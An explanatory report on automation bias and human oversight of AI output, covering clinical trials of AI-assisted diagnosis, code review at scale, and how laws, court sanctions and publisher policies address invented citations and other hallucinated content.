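Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or against better evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributed this bias to how people allocate their attention. If that is right, busy experts are at risk too.

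Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of electrocardiograms in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to patients receiving unnecessary drugs.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the effect was much larger. The researchers told 27 radiologists that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each of 50 mammograms. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the accuracy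 of very experienced radiologists still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested the same problem with a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group's recommendations were free of errors, but the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the other group's recommendations for three of the six cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically.

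Three assessors graded the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

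The harm in the flawed cases was probably greater than 14 points. Both groups received sound advice on three cases. If they did equally well on those, the whole difference comes from the other three, where it would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

However, the trial had no group without AI advice, so the difference between the two groups combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. If physicians scored 70% without advice, 85% with good advice and 60% with bad advice, the groups would differ by 25 points, but bad advice would account for only 10 of them. The trial therefore doesn't support the researchers' claim that the whole difference is due to automation bias.

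Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* by having 46 dermatology physicians answer each question alone first. The physicians then saw an answer, with citations, from a retrieval system built on Meta's Llama-4 Scout, and could change their own answers. None of the system's errors were planted. The table shows all 736 decisions.

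| | Right after seeing the AI's answer | Wrong after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the system clearly helped overall. The physicians didn't follow it blindly. In the 48 decisions where a physician was right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times (65%). But in the other 17 the physician gave up a correct answer, and the 12-point rise in average accuracy doesn't show these losses.

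### When the model is better than its reviewer

A human reviewer and an AI system together may be less accurate than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

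The result depended strongly on which of the two was better to begin with. One set of experiments they cite used the same design for different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Across all the experiments, a person and an AI working together did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. If so, human review will help less as models improve, unless the reviewer has information that the model lacks.

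The experiments varied greatly, and most of the effects came from tasks where people chose among fixed options. Most of the studies also predate the wide use of chatbots. For tasks where people created something, such as writing, the pooled effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not statistically significant. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents an error that would kill someone.

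Trials with language models show a similar pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 US physicians access to GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

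Later trials found that access to AI did help physicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In the other, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI advice improved diagnosis. The physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. The figures from Chanda and colleagues are consistent with this. Their system was right on about 87% of the 192 questions that three physicians had each rated, while the physicians who used it were right in 82.6% of all their decisions.

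These comparisons make the model look better than it would in a real consultation, because a written case already contains the relevant facts. In a real consultation, somebody first has to ask the patient the right questions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations.

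### Explanations and sources

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether reviewers catch more errors when a model explains its answer. The study split 80 online workers into five groups that saw different material, and each worker judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims were hard because their writers had tried to fool people. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, wrote the explanations and gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

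| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people judged claims about as accurately with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and explanations took them one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than with the claim alone. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they didn't seem to notice the errors.

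Neither proposed fix was better than just showing people the passages. Showing them arguments for both sides made them less likely to follow ChatGPT when it was wrong, but they lost much of the benefit when it was right. Showing the passages and the explanation together was not significantly better than showing either one alone.

The best format therefore depends on the purpose. From the figures in the table, explanations give higher average accuracy than passages as long as the model is wrong on fewer than about 30% of claims, so they suit someone who wants quick answers from a good model. But reviewers need to catch the model's errors, and passages were much better for that, at 54% against 35%. These figures are rough because each group had only 16 people and the model was old.

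Other research shows that people can't rely on false text to sound false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model told to argue for or against it. Both kinds of conversation shifted beliefs substantially, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants who heard arguments for the theory rated the model as more informative than those who heard arguments against it. A later correction reversed the effect, which is a reason to tell readers when a published answer turns out to be wrong.

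The format of an explanation can matter too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested several formats on radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses, as *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. Vaccaro and colleagues, however, found that explanations made no significant difference on average across their experiments. This may be because steps help only if the reader can check them, and many of the explanations in those experiments may not have been checkable.

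Citations are supposed to help readers catch these errors by letting them check the source. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether each citation supported the system's answer, regardless of what they thought of the answer.

| | No citation seemed to support the AI | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong: physician switched to the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
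| AI wrong, physician right: physician kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The system was right on 93% of questions where a citation supported its answer and 66% where none did, so citations were useful evidence. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The bottom row contains only 48 decisions, and the citations were not assigned at random. Physicians who already found the answer persuasive may have read the source more generously, in which case the citation didn't change their minds.

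Even so, the result is a reason for caution in using sources, because a passage can support an answer that is wrong for the patient. For example, a guideline can support a treatment in general but be the wrong guideline for somebody with kidney disease.

### Four ways to make reviewers better

Showing reviewers how uncertain an answer is would help most if it made them slow down on the answers most likely to be wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of displaying the AI's confidence, but *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit from a more elaborate signal. The study randomised 72 physicians trained in AI and gave them all ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and,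 for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three other language models.

The group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small. The study design can't separate the effect of the general warning from the effect of rating each case. The researchers also wrote the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations themselves, and other models may detect such errors more easily than errors that language models share. If all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the signal would be green despite the error.

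Another idea is to make reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the AI's answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept an AI's suggestion, reduced overreliance. But all the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues had committed to an answer first, and when the AI was wrong they still gave up a third of their correct answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI advice improved diagnosis whether it came as a first or second opinion. Recording a first judgment at least lets a hospital see how often the AI leads reviewers to change right answers to wrong ones.

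Training is the most common recommendation but one of the least tested. The physicians in the first Pakistan trial had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice, so training doesn't fully protect people from errors. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Akhtar (2025), in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, registered another trial in which every doctor receives training and only access to ChatGPT varies. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes the trial's 60 participants. This design tests whether trained doctors benefit from ChatGPT. To test the training itself, a trial would have to randomise who receives it and then give everyone the same flawed advice.

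People may learn more from being fooled than from a course. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students, 71% of whom had no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Students who had come across several fabricated citations rated their own checking 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. In the paper's interpretation, students start checking after they encounter a hallucination. But checking could instead be the cause, since students who check more citations will find more fabricated ones.

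A second reviewer should help if the two work independently. None of these trials compared one reviewer with two, so the benefit in the earlier calculation is hypothetical. Still, the calculation suggests that the second reviewer should work from the original text and sources, without seeing the first reviewer's approval, which would give them a reason to relax. Choosing someone with different knowledge would also help, such as a pharmacist if the first reviewer is a doctor.

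### Do rare errors make reviewers less watchful?

Reviewers probably miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Someone who reads 99 correct claims in a row may similarly stop expecting errors.

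Most trials with flawed advice can't test whether reviewers catch rare errors, because the advice contains so many. In the Pakistan trial, half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong, and in the mammogram study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. Reviewers in these trials had more chances to become suspicious than they would with a good current model, so the results may overstate how well people catch errors in ordinary work. But participants in an experiment have no real patient to worry about, which could make them less careful than usual.

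One trial with rare errors had a fairly reassuring result. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without help from an image model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%), and the pathologist adopted its wrong answer in 12 of those. That rate of one in ten is much lower than in the mammogram study, but it doesn't show that rare errors are easier to resist, because the tasks, readers and definitions of harm all differ. An image model's label also comes without persuasive text.

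Even if reviewers become less watchful, a more accurate model is still safer. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false and reviewers catch 60% of them, 20 errors get through. If a better model makes only 10 false claims, at most 10 errors get through, even if reviewers catch none. The review becomes less valuable, however, because a reviewer whose catch rate falls to 40% would read 1,000 claims to find four errors.

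A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors among the claims and counting how many the reviewers find. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. Planting errors also makes them more frequent, which may keep reviewers alert, but the company has to remove every planted error before it releases the text.

### More output than people can review

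Reviewers can only catch errors in text they read. Software companies have the best records of whether people review the work, because developers normally submit each change as a "pull request" that colleagues can comment on and approve before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. The company reached it after ten months, by which time about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

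| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1× | 3.1× |
| People acting as reviewers | 1× | 1.5× |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. An approval without comment could mean that the reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or that nobody read it, and the records don't show which.

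The percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. Later there were 310, and 32% of them, about 99, had none. The number of changes that no person reviewed therefore rose about ninefold, even though people reviewed more changes in total than before.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not revert a larger share of merged changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This suggests that some of the lost human review had caught little, or that the automated reviewers caught as much. But these measures miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, some of which take years to appear. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may see different results.

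Public projects also review AI-written code less often, though the cause is less clear. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with AI were closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a few prolific contributors whose code gets little review, rather than from reviewers being generally more lenient towards AI's code.

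When people do review AI-written code, they seem to give it at least as much attention as other code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written pull requests received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion.

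This makes limited capacity a more likely explanation than carelessness. He and his colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review. Without such a decision, a busy team may approve a change to the payment system with as little review as a new button colour.

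## Do laws, sanctions and company procedures reduce errors?

A rule reduces errors only if it gets somebody to act, such as a developer who tests a model before release or a lawyer who reads the cases cited in a brief. Governments, courts, journals and companies have introduced such rules, but few researchers have compared error rates with and without them. Courts have the best records, because judges publish many of the errors they find.

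### How a rule could prevent an error

Suppose an airline's chatbot sometimes gives the wrong refund rule. If the airline had to test the chatbot before launch, it would learn that, say, 3% of refund answers are wrong, and a disclosure rule would require it to tell customers and regulators. Making one manager responsible would stop the web team and the legal department from each assuming the other is checking. A verification rule could require a program to compare every refund answer with the published policy before a customer sees it. If the airline also had to report its failures, other airlines could look for the same fault in their own chatbots.

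Liability gives the airline a financial reason to do all this. If wrong answers cost customers $100,000 a year, a $20,000 checking program looks like a waste of money to an airline that never has to compensate them. If the airline is liable, the program pays for itself once it prevents a fifth of the losses.

But a rule reduces errors only to the extent that the step it requires prevents or catches them. A reviewer who gave approval after reading only the model's own summary, for example, would miss most of the errors.

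### What NIST, the EU and ISO ask for

NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, is voluntary. It focuses on governance, the origin of content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents. On confabulation, it suggests that organisations verify the sources and citations in a model's output, both before release and while the system is in use. It also suggests that they test claims about a model's abilities with validated methods instead of relying on a few anecdotes, and that they set minimum performance thresholds for deciding whether to release a system. Each organisation picks its own thresholds, so one company could accept 1% wrong answers and another 20%.

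The EU's AI Act is binding, but its requirements for human oversight (Article 14) and accuracy (Article 15) apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can get a loan. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because it invents facts. The category includes tools that help judges research the law, but generally not the tools that lawyers use to write briefs.

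Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. However, the article doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch, and the trial with trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias is only weak protection against it.

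Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and providers must state the level and the metric in the instructions for use. This comes closest to requiring a measured error rate, but it sets no minimum and leaves the choice of metric largely to the provider. The provider of model A in the earlier example could state that the model answers 30% of all questions wrongly, without mentioning that 33% of its attempted answers are wrong. The article also requires the European Commission to encourage common benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually limit providers' choice of metric.

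Neither article applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, had postponed the high-risk duties. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products EU safety law already covers, such as toys.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A company that adopts it must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its systems, run internal audits and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that the company does this. The company decides what to measure, so a certificate shows that it has a procedure for dealing with errors, but not that its systems make few of them.

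| | Status | Measured error rate | Maximum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 600-1 | Voluntary | Recommended | Organisation decides |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Not required | None |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Provider must declare accuracy | "Appropriate", with no figure |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Organisation decides what to measure | None |

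### Counting invented cases in court

Since *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, courts in dozens of countries have dealt with invented citations. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting their decisions in April 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, a choice he describes as a judgment call. He doesn't try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

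| Date | Decisions listed worldwide | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 | Willison |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

The first figure comes from a blog post by Willison (2025), the October figure from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, and the latest from *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The total has grown about twentyfold in eighteen months.

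One news site's figure of 1,598 US cases by June 2026 must be roughly the worldwide total. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) gives 1,600 cases from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States. Even in October, Vaquill found only 1,492 US entries.

Most of those entries involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill counted 885 US entries for people who represented themselves and 587 that involved a lawyer. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally classifies 64 of 100 British entries as involving people who represented themselves and 18 as involving lawyers or law firms. Lee also includes suspected and disputed cases, so the total isn't comparable with Charlotin's figure for Britain.

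Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors and classed 53% as fabricated citations, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations. A rule that only requires lawyers to confirm that each case exists would therefore miss nearly half of these errors.

Even the full database is an undercount. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many hallucinations go unnoticed and that judges don't mention all the ones they notice. Also, most US decisions come from state trial courts, which rarely publish them where Charlotin could easily find them.

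### Why the count can't show whether sanctions work

The number of decisions depends on three things:

decisions = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share that a court notices and writes about

The database counts only court decisions, so its count can rise even when sanctions reduce errors. Suppose that in one year people submit 10,000 AI-assisted filings, 2% contain invented material, and courts discuss a tenth of those in decisions. That makes 20 decisions. The next year people submit 30,000 such filings, sanctions have cut the share with invented material to 1%, and courts discuss a fifth of those. The count rises to 60, although each filing is half as likely to contain invented material.

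AI use has certainly grown. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers are probably also better at detecting errors, since they now know what to look for. The growth of the database is therefore poor evidence that sanctions have failed.

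The count has recently begun to fall, but this is equally poor evidence that sanctions work. Robert reports 462 decisions in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in about the first eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

Some of the decline also comes from a delay in recording decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, so the other 944 of the 2,334 decisions must date from before 2026. If the second quarter's decisions were spread evenly, about 1,630 of those now in the database date from before 17 May, but the database listed only 1,455 on that day. Charlotin must have added about 175 of them later, and he will presumably add more decisions from recent months too.

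The role of better models is also uncertain. Queen and Zou found that recent models rarely invent references, but *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented references did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Errors may also be changing form, since search is better at preventing invented references than false descriptions of real sources. A judge has to read the cited case to notice a false description.

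### Are the penalties large enough?

Courts have responded very differently to similar errors. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction, and 158 record a payment of more than $1. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, but these figures include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. Some other entries record only a warning.

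A lawyer who thought only about money would compare the cost of checking with the expected penalty. Suppose it takes an hour to check a brief, at a cost of $300. Without the check, there is a 5% chance that the brief contains an invented case, and the court notices half of such cases and fines the lawyer $3,000. The expected fine is

0.05 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $75

The fine would have to be $12,000 to justify the hour on its own. In practice it deters even less, because most entries record no payment. Most of the incentive must therefore come from suspension, lost clients and the duty to represent people properly.

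A Louisiana case shows that a known error doesn't always lead to a proper check. A law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft of a lawyer's brief. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. According to The Straits Times, the judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

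Some courts also base the penalty on what lawyers do after someone discovers the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, another appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said a lighter penalty might have been enough if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected the filing. This approach may speed up corrections even if it doesn't prevent the original errors.

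Sanctions are less suited to people without lawyers, who make up the largest group in the US data. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. The threat of a fine can't deter people from a mistake they don't know they could make. Making citations cheaper to check may work better for this group. The Free Law Project, a US nonprofit, offers free tools that compare citations with real court records.

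Courts have also started to require verification in advance. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and descriptions of holdings are not fabricated. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions another rule change that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit, which decided *Fletcher*, considered a certificate for AI use but did not adopt one. A certificate reminds lawyers to check, but *Mata v. Avianca* showed that a lawyer can sign without checking.

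### Reports that nobody checked

Review procedures at large professional firms can also fail. In 2025, the Australian government published a report by Deloitte on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report cost about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

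Deloitte issued a corrected version that October, disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o system for part of the work, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The government said the recommendations had not changed. The firm's reviewers and the department's staff could have looked up the references before publication, but an outside expert found the problem. The risk of having to refund a fee gives a firm some reason to check its work, but only if clients or readers discover the errors.

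Other firms have had the same problem as Deloitte. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*, reported AI hallucinations in a publication by KPMG, one of Deloitte's main competitors. Yin cites an April 2026 case in which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell acknowledged that AI hallucinations had caused errors in a court filing.

A company policy can also cover the wrong tools. ChatGPT is the tool named most often in Vaquill's lawyer entries, but around 30 to 40 entries name products sold specifically to lawyers, and most don't identify a tool. A firm that banned only ChatGPT would still be exposed to false citations, so the policy should require a check of every citation, whichever tool produced it.

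### Who pays for a false answer?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for incorrect information its chatbot gave a customer. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It said he could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

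The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for information from its chatbot and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule through a link in the chatbot's answer. The tribunal rejected both arguments in February 2024. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of its website more than another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked, so the case isn't evidence that a language model hallucinated, but the airline's responsibility didn't depend on the technology.

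The regional court in Munich applied a similar idea to generated search summaries in LG München I (2026). Google AI Overviews had confused a publisher with unrelated companies and falsely linked it to subscription scams. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the first source cited didn't mention the publisher.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the basis for liability as unusual. German courts usually treat a search engine as a guide to other people's content, so its operator has to act only after learning of an obvious violation. The Munich court held that an AI Overview is Google's own statement, because it answers the question in new words and can contain claims that appear on none of the linked pages. Otherwise the publisher might have had nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages had never made the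 claim.

Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if the audience could have checked it. It added that Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The court also thought Google could feasibly compare a summary with its sources.

On 28 May 2026, the court banned most of the disputed statements, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each violation. The ruling is an interim injunction from a court of first instance, and Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) reports that Google plans to appeal. The publisher had complained to Google before going to court, so the ruling leaves some doubt about whether Google would be liable without a complaint.

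By the time of the ruling, Google was already showing a different summary, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The complaint may have led to this correction, but the correction concerned only one answer. Neither the Canadian nor the German case shows whether the companies' other answers became more accurate.

### Invented references in science

Most invented references get through the several layers of review in scientific publishing. Yin estimates that 78.8% of non-existent references pass moderation at arXiv, a large archive of preprints (papers posted before publication). Moderators there don't systematically check reference lists, though the rate of invented references is 4.5 times as high in the manuscripts they reject as in those they accept. Yin also checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had references matching no known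 work, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

Invented references are spread thinly across many papers, and the number of papers whose references are mostly unmatched has hardly grown. A few careless authors therefore don't fully explain the problem, and a journal that inspects only suspicious-looking papers would miss many invented references. Teams with fewer previous publications are more likely to include them.

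Publishers have also been slow to correct the papers. The *Lancet* audit found invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers, and The Decoder reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those papers. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that none of the retractions were for the fake references and that the corrections didn't address them. The affected papers included 79 systematic reviews, which doctors use to write treatment guidelines.

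Some organisations have introduced stricter rules. arXiv now threatens authors with a one-year ban if they submit unchecked model output, including invented sources. ICLR, a leading AI conference, required authors to disclose their use of language models for its 2026 meeting and warned that it could reject papers that broke the rule. Even so, GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported more than 50 hallucinations in papers submitted to the conference. The rule therefore didn't stop every error, but without a comparison, we can't tell whether it reduced them.

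Journals could automatically look up every reference before publication. *GhostCite* (2026) ran this kind of check on about 2.2 million citations from eight AI and security conferences and flagged 2,530 (roughly 0.1%) as potentially problematic. A chatbot would be unreliable for this check, since the language models tested in the same paper judged citations correctly only 38% of the time on average.

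Even checking references against a database may become less reliable. When a paper cites a work that doesn't exist, Google Scholar can create an entry for it, and Yin finds that such entries are increasing. A checker that accepts any entry as proof that a work exists would then approve later citations of the invented work.

### A study that could settle the question

Journals provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) analysed 5,114 journals and over 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had adopted policies on AI, mostly requiring authors to disclose its use. The use of AI writing tools grew just as much in journals with a policy as in those without. The study also examined the full text of 75,000 papers published since 2023, and only 76 of them disclosed any use of AI.

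This is good evidence that disclosure rules have little effect on AI use and that authors mostly ignore them, but it doesn't measure errors. A policy could leave use unchanged and still lead authors to check their references more carefully. Journals also chose whether to adopt a policy, and those that expected the most AI-written papers may have been the most likely to adopt one.

Court rules offer a better opportunity, because some courts require verification and others don't. Researchers could take random samples of filings from both groups, before and after the rule, and run every citation through the same checker. The estimated effect would be

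effect = (after − before, with the rule) − (after − before, without it)

If invented citations fell from 10 to 6 per 1,000 filings in courts with the rule and from 10 to 8 in courts without it, the rule's estimated effect would be a reduction of 2 per 1,000. Subtracting the change in the courts without the rule removes the effect of better models, as long as both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule. The researchers would check the filings themselves, so the estimate wouldn't depend on how many errors the judges noticed.

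The study would have to be large, because even a simple comparison would need about 27,000 filings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 6 and 8 per 1,000. An automatic checker could handle that many, and running it on filings from before ChatGPT would show how often it raises false alarms. Lawyers would also have to read a smaller sample to find filings that misrepresent real cases.

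For an even stronger test, a court with electronic filing could show a random half of users a warning about invented cases and a link to a free citation checker, then check both groups' filings for invented cases. Better models and wider use would affect both groups equally, so any difference larger than chance would be due to the warning and the link.
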